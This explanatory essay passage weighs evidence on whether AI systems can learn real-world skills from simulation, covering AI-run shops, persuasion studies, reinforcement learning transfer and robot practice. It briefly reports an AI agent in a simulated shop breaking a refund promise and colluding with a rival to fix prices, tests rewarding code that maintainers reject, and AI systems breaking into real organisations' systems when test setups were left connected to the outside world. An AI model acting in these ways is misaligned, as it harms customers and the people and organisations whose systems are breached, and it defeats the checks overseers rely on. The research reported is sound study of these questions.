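
Past transactions are therefore a good guide only to small changes in familiar products. The system itself can also make them out of date. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people adapt to the change. Reed credits the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley with the similar point that the tasks in an economy may shift in response to AI systems, which makes it hard to train a system for the next task without deploying it.

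Reed illustrates this with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within five minutes of play his plan has almost nothing to do with the game. He expects much the same to happen when a system that has only improved itself inside a data centre starts acting in the world.

Researchers have tested something close to this in *Diplomacy*, a game for seven players that depends on informal alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program by self-play, with no human games, on a version in which players can't talk. It learned a style of play that didn't fit with that of programs trained on human games, and the researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. In a follow-up the next year, they trained a program to maximise

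E[reward] − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the program's policy, τ is a policy that imitates human players, D measures how much the two differ, and λ sets the penalty for differing. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is imitation. In between, the program looks for better moves while still playing in a way that makes sense to people. Two versions of it played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had a higher average score than everyone who played more than two games.

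So simulated practice can produce a player that outperforms people in a game where success depends on other people, provided that human records keep the simulated players realistic. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Reed's claim, and it also supports Lee, because the program needed the records. *Diplomacy* is still much easier to simulate than a market, because its rules never change and its players choose only from a fixed list of moves.

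### How closely language models imitate people

A developer without records of the right customers could use a language model to simulate them. How well this works depends heavily on whether the developer needs to predict a group or an individual.

Groups are easier to simulate than individuals. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 people had said how likely they were to buy personal care products. The researchers asked language models to react in words as if they were shoppers, then converted each reaction to a score from 1 to 5. The models' results reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. But the surveys measured intentions, and people often don't buy what they say they will.

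Individuals are much harder to simulate. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), researchers gave language models a person's answers to hundreds of questions and had them predict how that person would respond in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the real and predicted answers was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% (0.2²) of the variation between people. A model like this might help a shop choose a price, which depends on the average customer, but it would be little help in negotiating with a particular supplier.

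Simulated users also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people play customers in a widely used test of customer-service agents, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and showed less frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them. An agent trained with such users would get most of its practice on unusually patient customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that changing which language model played the user could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

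Another possible problem, raised by one of Lee's commenters, is that a language model running a simulated world may make events turn out as they would in a novel, because it was trained on a great deal of fiction.

### A simulated shop and real ones

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run both real and simulated shops. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an AI agent runs a vending machine business, ordering stock by email, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and scores each model by its average final bank balance across five runs.

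The agents start with $500. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 ($5,478) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ($3,591). In a later test with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These simulated profits aren't superhuman, since Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the standard version.

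The real shop began as a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of it under the name Claudius. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the office mainly added physical goods and human customers to the simulation.

Claudius lost money, mostly because of how it dealt with those customers. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold the cubes at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, then used those codes to get it to lower prices for other people. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it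 brought them back within days. It also made mistakes that customers hadn't caused, such as telling people to pay into an account that didn't exist and claiming that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer.

In a second phase, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Nobody had trained the newer models to run a shop. Anthropic credits several changes, including better tools for research and stock control, and a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff made these changes based on what they had learned from watching the first phase, though the model itself had learned very little from running the shop.

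Customers kept finding new weaknesses. One proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, and the AI agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another customer convinced Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage. Futurism reports that the newsroom's machine started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters got the machine to give away its entire stock.

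The simulated customers had the opposite problem, in that Claude could mistreat them without consequences. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a simulated customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because every dollar mattered. It also agreed with a rival machine to fix bottled water prices. A real customer might have complained to the bank or warned colleagues, and real price-fixing is a crime. The simulation rewarded both decisions, which makes it a poor place to learn how to keep customers.

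The second version of Vending-Bench improves on the first by adding dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, all based on lessons from real shops. As Lee's argument predicts, someone had to run a real shop to find out what the simulated one lacked.

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a store in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees to manage. According to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), it kept ordering candles, bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff but then put them on sale, and made scheduling errors that closed the shop for several days.

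KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, though its makers thought this unlikely. Bloomberg reported that the store soon lost about $13,000, and that Luna calculated it needed to take about $500 a day to break even. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports that the store's total revenue at one point was only $2,000, or four days' worth at that rate. In it, Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each task individually but might lack some strategic element needed to make a profit. A visitor in September found no customers in the store.

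Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona, shows why a short trial can mislead. Two weeks after the café opened, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Many of the early customers probably came for the novelty.

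The gap between simulated profits and real losses may partly reflect things other than an unrealistic simulation. The best simulated results came from larger Claude models than the one running the San Francisco store, and a vending machine has no shop assistants or expensive lease. Many new shops and cafés run by people also fail, and nobody ran the same store with a human manager for comparison. The customers' behaviour is better evidence that the simulation is unrealistic, because a designer would have had trouble anticipating tungsten cubes, onion contracts and invented elections.

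### Persuading people without training for it

Persuasion is a real task because other people decide whether it works, and AI systems have become better than experts at one form of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy issues in typed conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

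The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

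The systems were ordinary commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers gave them written instructions and did not train them to persuade. This is a serious problem for the view that superhuman skill at a real task requires practising it, although the systems had benefited from real trials in at least two ways.

The instructions in the prompt came from researchers' trial and error in earlier experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight strategies in conversations with tens of thousands of people. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. If the instruction helped the newer models as much, it accounts for about half of their lead over the debaters.

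The companies' own training may also have helped, since its later stage usually relies on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate convincing answers higher. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in the 2025 experiments, apparently because of changes in this later stage. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which changes mattered.

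The 2025 experiments also tested deliberate practice with data from real people. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. This is a kind of simulated listener. At each turn, the persuading system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one that the listener model rated highest. Suppose the replies' true effects have a standard deviation of σ, and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with them. With 12 replies, the chosen one will then be better than average by about

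1.63 × ρ × σ

The method added 2.32 points for the open models tested but only 0.63 for the commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been more consistent, which would make σ small and give the listener less to choose between. Training open models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. So a simulated listener built from real records can improve a persuader, but most of the commercial models' ability had other sources.

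Much of this skill at persuasion probably came from reading. Text persuasion is one of the few real tasks that the internet records directly, because people have argued there for decades. Reed allows for this by listing some communications and marketing work, along with programming, as exceptions to his claim about missing data. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a system always needs its own practice than against Reed's claim.

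The experts' results fit Sotala's evidence that practice teaches little without good feedback. The canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters despite having held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, though they may not have been used to typing to strangers. Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching could see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

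The AI systems' advantage was mostly speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Speed is a real advantage, as it was for the table tennis robot, but it isn't evidence that the systems understand people better than experts do.

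Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. A system trained on ratings taken straight after a conversation would learn what changes people's answers that day. To learn what changes their minds for longer, it would have to wait months for the result of each attempt, or practise on a simulated listener built from data that had taken months to collect.

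## From problems with checkable answers to ordinary work

A program can check a sum in a fraction of a second, whereas a system learning to persuade people may have to wait months to find out whether an argument had a lasting effect. AI companies have therefore trained language models heavily on checkable tasks, mostly mathematics and code, and the models have become very good at them. Most jobs consist largely of work that no program can check, so how well the models can do those jobs depends heavily on how much of this skill carries over.

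### How a model learns from marked answers

Training often starts from a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to continue text. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, perhaps eight, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program compares each answer with the correct one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward r of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In a common version of the method, each attempt then gets an advantage

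A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training algorithm makes the words in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

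If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. AlphaGo Zero never had this difficulty, because every game of self-play had a winner.

Reed thinks this kind of training makes models good at whatever they practise and little else. The opposing view is that solving thousands of hard problems also teaches habits that help with almost any task, such as breaking it into steps and checking the result. If that is right, a company could give a model much of the ability it needs for ordinary jobs by training it on mathematics and code, without having it practise those jobs.

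### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains on other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

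To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers used one base model with 14 billion parameters and one set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, and two copies to imitate a larger model's solutions. The table gives average scores out of 100. For imitation, each row shows the score of the better of the two models.

| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
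|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and spotting false claims | 45.7 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Practising only mathematics raised scores on other tests, but very unevenly. About two thirds of the gain in the second row comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Coding rose from 29.7 to 40.6, the medical exam from 37.6 to 40.2, and following instructions from 69.2 to 70.0. A program can mark the answers to all of these tests, so they don't measure transfer to work that a program can't mark.

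Imitation may have done worse because it changed the model more. Huan and colleagues found that it shifted the probabilities of many words that had nothing to do with the task, whereas reinforcement learning mainly shifted those of logical words such as "but" and "so". In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it stays closer to what it was already doing and forgets less.

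In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of four copies of a smaller base model on 5,000 problems from a single field (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles), then tested every copy on all four fields. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
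|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practising puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already read a lot of mathematics, so nearly any practice at reasoning could help it use what it had read. It had probably read much less about logic problems and puzzles, and it learned to solve those mainly by practising them. This suggests that training on mathematics may do little to teach skills that are rare in written records.

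Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The base model scored about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer, and mathematics training raised its score only to 19.6%. The model could have gained that much by learning to finish its answers in the required form. *REASONING GYM* (2025) also describes an early jump in reward as models learn the answer format. It reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games.

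Practice in one subject can also damage another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first, the science score reached 40.8%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, whereas Huan and colleagues saw coding improve. How much a skill transfers evidently depends on the starting model and the details of training, so no single experiment gives a general rate.

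*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closest to ordinary work because it includes open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. For these, the reward came from a reward model, a neural network that scores answers roughly as people would. Training on chat requests with this reward improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a marking program. But gains on open-ended requests required the reward model. These gains grew as the training requests became more open-ended, while gains from a marking program levelled off regardless of the training requests.

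This supports Reed, since practice on checkable tasks was a poor substitute for practice on open-ended ones. The study doesn't show that open-ended practice has to happen in the world, because its reward model ran on a computer. But a reward model scores an answer without information about what happens when someone acts on it, which is the weakness Silver and Sutton see in human prejudgement. The study also used small models and single replies, which is very different from months of office work.

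### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to do something it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

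1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Averaged over a set of problems, this is known as pass@k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first but never solves the second, for an average of 50%. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

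Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts kept falling.

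One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may find the right answer by guessing. Answers in one of the competitions used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only when the reasoning is also correct, and argues that training does encourage correct reasoning. But guessing can't explain every success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from a school mathematics set and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

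The pattern extends to agents that use software tools. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with the versions their developers had released after further training, on three sets of agent tasks, one of which involves finding and buying products on a simulated shopping site. With 128 attempts at each shopping task, one base model solved 88% of the tasks at least once, while the trained version solved 56%. However, the trained version solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, and the base model solved none of them every time. The trained version is clearly better for a shop that wants orders handled correctly on the first try, but the base model might be better for a laboratory that can test hundreds of ideas and needs one good one.

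The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models had extra instructions and a more forgiving way of calling tools. The trained models ran without these because they performed worse with them. The main tests also switched off the trained models' extended reasoning. Developers don't fully disclose their training, so reinforcement learning may not be responsible for all of the difference. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, reports the opposite result. Training excluded every question the model had never solved, yet the trained model solved some of them. The model may already have had a small chance of solving those questions before training, because a limited number of attempts can miss rare successes.

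*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of a model learning a new skill. The researchers adapted a game about robot-sorting factories into a new programming language, so no model could have read solutions in it. On one family of problems, a small model failed in all 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and once the model occasionally produced full solutions, they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 training steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family.

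*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also presents partial credit as the remedy. It found that frequent, accurate rewards can teach behaviour a base model almost never shows. Partial credit requires a way to measure progress before anyone has succeeded. A program can pass seven of its twenty tests, but it's harder to measure how close a failed Alzheimer's drug came to being a cure.

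Cai and colleagues instead found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then went back to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems their models could solve in 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' share. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. But like demonstrations bought from bankers, a teacher's solutions can't by themselves make a model better than the teacher.

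Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reconciles much of this by asking whether the base model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a whole solution. If it does both, training mostly makes success more reliable. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination if some attempts succeed. Qu's small models often mastered every step but learned nothing from training because they never happened to combine the steps. A few worked examples of the combination were enough to get learning started.

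Knowing the steps isn't enough if a model almost never combines them into a whole solution. If it does so once in a million attempts, a training run that makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems has less than a 2% chance of producing even one success. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that models could learn to solve chains of three to five linked problems if earlier training had included chains of two, but not otherwise.

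Whether training carries over also depends on how new the required skill is. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often handle both at once. They did much worse when the starting conditions called for a different kind of solution, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics, models mostly failed even to combine skills they had mastered separately, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

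This evidence doesn't imply a fixed limit on reinforcement learning, but it suggests that for a language model to go well beyond its starting point, each round of training would need to put harder solutions within reach. AlphaGo Zero made rare good moves common, searched from there for better ones, and repeated this for millions of games. A language model could do something similar, but ordinary training often makes its attempts more alike, which leaves fewer unusual successes for the next round to reinforce.

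### Physics questions written from a simulator

Physics has far fewer problems with known answers than mathematics does. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, used a simulator to make more. Their system, Sim2Reason, builds random arrangements of objects such as blocks, pulleys and springs, then simulates and records their motion. It then writes a question in words, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. A model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the recorded value.

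Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations*, describes the training as placing language models inside virtual worlds, where they learn by observation and interaction. In the experiments, though, the models practised by reading physics problems and writing answers, and never saw or moved anything.

The researchers trained five models, most of them on about 6,400 questions, and tested them on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad. Scores rose by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points (5 to 10 in the paper's abstract). The test is too small to measure the gains precisely, but all five models improved. One of the larger models went from 19.8% to 25.2%, which is about four more questions, and from 34.4% to 52.3% on mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam.

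The best of the five scored 40.0% on the Olympiad questions. A model that other researchers had trained on more than 5,000 physics problems written by people scored 38.6%, or one fewer correct answer. So for this purpose, simulated questions were about as good as human-written ones, and a simulator can generate as many as needed.

The simulated questions needed careful filtering. Suppose a block slides down a wedge that can itself move. A model might treat the two as one object and still get the right number, in which case training would reward bad physics. The researchers removed or joined parts of each scene, simulated it again and threw out the questions whose answers stayed the same, about 15% of the total. Training raised the smallest model's Olympiad score from 5.7% to 13.2% with the filter, but only to 7.1% without it.

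The models went from questions written by a program to Olympiad questions written by people about the same kind of physics. Prabhudesai and colleagues call this transfer from simulation to the real world, but an Olympiad question is not the real world in the sense that matters for robots. Like the simulator's questions, it typically describes an idealised pulley or a frictionless slope, and it has a known answer. The result is useful evidence that a simulator can replace missing exercises, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could work out why a particular machine keeps jamming.

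### High scores and rejected work

There is now little doubt that models can become very good at tests with checkable answers. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version by September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

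Such results may not mean that AI is progressing at everything. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter article, AI companies treat popular tests as training goals. They can't train on the test questions, but they pay large sums for new data that looks almost the same. The article also reported no sign that language models were becoming far better than any human in a narrow field, as AlphaGo had. That conclusion now looks doubtful for mathematics, since hardly any mathematician could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The point about training goals is still a good one, because scores can rise quickly on a test that companies are aiming at while other work improves slowly.

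Software shows the difference well because people can judge the same code that automated tests have graded. SWE-bench gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions. Reed says the maintainers of those projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass. His figure probably comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had maintainers review such solutions and reported in March 2026 that they would not have merged about half of them, after allowing for the fact that maintainers also reject some code written by people.

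A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, breaks something the tests don't cover or ignores the project's conventions. If training rewards only the tests, every passing solution earns the same reward, whether or not a maintainer would accept it. More practice then makes the model better at passing tests without necessarily making its code more acceptable. The comparison slightly underrates the models, because a human programmer would normally get the maintainer's comments and try again. But those comments are the kind of feedback Reed thinks a system shut in a data centre would lack.

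Research has a similar gap. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with an OpenAI model gave a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and experts reject plenty of human research too. But the result matters for the plan to automate AI research first, because the agents could already do the part that a program can check. It is harder to grade how well they decide which experiments would answer the question and whether the answer is convincing.

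Computer security is an exception that supports the case for simulated practice. In 2026, AI systems that had completed simulated attacks on practice networks also broke into real organisations' systems, when misconfigured tests left the AI systems connected to the outside world. The skill carried over because practice networks and real ones run the same kinds of software, so the sim-to-real gap was small.

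### One environment for each weakness

Reed finds further evidence in how companies make their training environments. Mechanize, a company that sells them, says that one engineer spends a week on each, addressing one weakness observed in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone would work this way if training generalised well. He quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that capabilities used to come in bundles with each larger model, "but now we put in the work to unlock each one".

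Companies would pay to fix an AI system's remaining weaknesses even if each training environment improved many skills at once, so their practice of building environments one at a time is weaker evidence than it seems that each one improves only a few. Building them this way need not be slow, since a thousand engineers could make about 50,000 a year and AI systems may increasingly do the work. It is harder for the engineer to recognise good work and write a program that rewards it. This is feasible for a common coding mistake, but much less feasible for a business strategy or a medical treatment that nobody has tried.

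The opposing reading is that the breadth of the whole collection of environments matters. Reed reports that Dario Amodei, when Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on this, repeatedly compared reinforcement learning to the early days of training on text. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a wide variety of web pages in 2019, could attempt translation and summarising although nobody had trained it specifically for either. Perhaps training in thousands of varied environments will likewise let models attempt jobs they were not specifically trained to do. The skills learned in any one environment would not have to generalise far, because a new job would usually resemble several that the model had already practised.

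Reed calls this a weak analogy and says that AI companies would have demonstrated such generalisation by now if they had it. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their training results private, so their silence is weak evidence that they lack it. The public experiments can't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together, and it scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained only on logic. This shows that mixing subjects can help a model learn the subjects in the mixture. Supporting Amodei's view would require evidence that a model also improves at kinds of work left out of the mixture, and keeps improving as the mixture grows from three subjects to thousands.

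The hardest test would be a job that has left few written records. Yang and colleagues found the most transfer in areas where a model had probably trained on the most text, so for such a job a broad set of environments would have to make up for the missing text.

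## How much real practice is enough, and what it costs

People usually learn a job with few written records by doing it, and several AI researchers expect AI systems to learn such jobs the same way. They think existing data and simulation can teach a system most of the skill, and that a fairly small amount of real experience will teach the rest. The amount depends on the job, and might range from an afternoon for stacking shelves to decades for treating a disease that progresses slowly.

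### Knowledge first, experience second

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that a robot needs prior knowledge first, because a learner that starts with nothing takes far too long to learn from its own attempts. He expects that once a robot can do something useful, its owners will put it to work, the experience will improve it, and they will trust it with more. Levine calls this cycle a flywheel. For example, a robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop. In 2025, his median guess was that robots could run a household in about five years.

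Levine sees a limited role for simulation. He says experience that a system invents for itself allows rehearsal but "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". A powerful enough system could simulate a great deal, but it would still have to get its information about the world from somewhere.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, puts more emphasis on a system's ability to learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he imagined producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but learns very fast and can go off to become a programmer or a doctor. The laboratory would build a system that can learn any job, and the system would learn its particular job after deployment, which would include a period of trial and error.

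Patel adds that copies of an AI system could pool what they learn, which people can't do. If copies worked in every occupation and what they learned was combined in one model, that model could become superhuman in breadth even without further improvements to its learning algorithm. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Unlike the explosion Aschenbrenner expects inside a data centre, it would depend on companies putting the copies to work.

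### What robots gained from a few hours of practice

Robots provide the best measurements of how much real practice adds. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, describe how Physical Intelligence's robots learn from their own attempts:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes a person takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds.
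3. The training software labels each action as good or bad by comparing progress with that prediction. If the robot takes 10 steps and the predicted number remaining falls from 100 to 50, it has gained 40 steps on the forecast, and the software would normally label the action good.
4. The policy trains on all the actions along with their labels. Afterwards the robot asks it only for good ones.

The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. It also learns to work faster, which human corrections rarely teach. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight. But Physical Intelligence had first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so practice completed a skill the model had learned mostly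 from real data, and simulation played little part.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in total, with people stepping in when necessary. Four of the tasks, such as brewing tea or mixing a cocktail, took three to five minutes each. Human raters scored each step of these four tasks 1, 0.5 or 0. A model that had only copied demonstrations averaged 0.68. Reinforcement learning on recorded successes and failures raised the average to 0.79, and live practice raised it to 0.91.

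If those averages were the chance of getting each step right, the robots would complete a six-step task about 10%, 24% and 57% of the time. Three robots worked on each long task, so at four minutes an attempt, they made at most about 180 attempts together. The learning method also mattered, since one that learned only from successful attempts reached just 0.73 in the same four hours.

Some robots have improved with even less real practice. *Learning from Failure* (2026) used models trained on videos of people to work out what a robot should have done at the points where it failed. The robot's average success rate on five tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after a round of 20 new attempts, and to 85.3% after a second round. QT-Opt, an early system that learned to grasp objects through reinforcement learning, needed over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA)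 Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but robots with prior knowledge evidently need much less real practice.

A simulator can also make the same amount of real practice go further. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two simulators that had learned from robot data, each given the same amount of real practice. On four real tasks, the more faithful simulator led to policies with success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher. On two of those tasks, the other simulator produced no improvement or a decline. With 25 trials per task, a 12-point gap is only three trials, but the more faithful simulator was ahead on all four tasks.

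Practice can't fix every failure. In *HELP* (2026), repeated practice brought robots above 90% success on every task except opening a refrigerator, where they stalled at 80%, probably because of the camera's position and the robot's mechanics. *WorldSample* (2026) describes another limit, the cost of physical trial and error, as the fundamental bottleneck for reinforcement learning in real-world robot manipulation.

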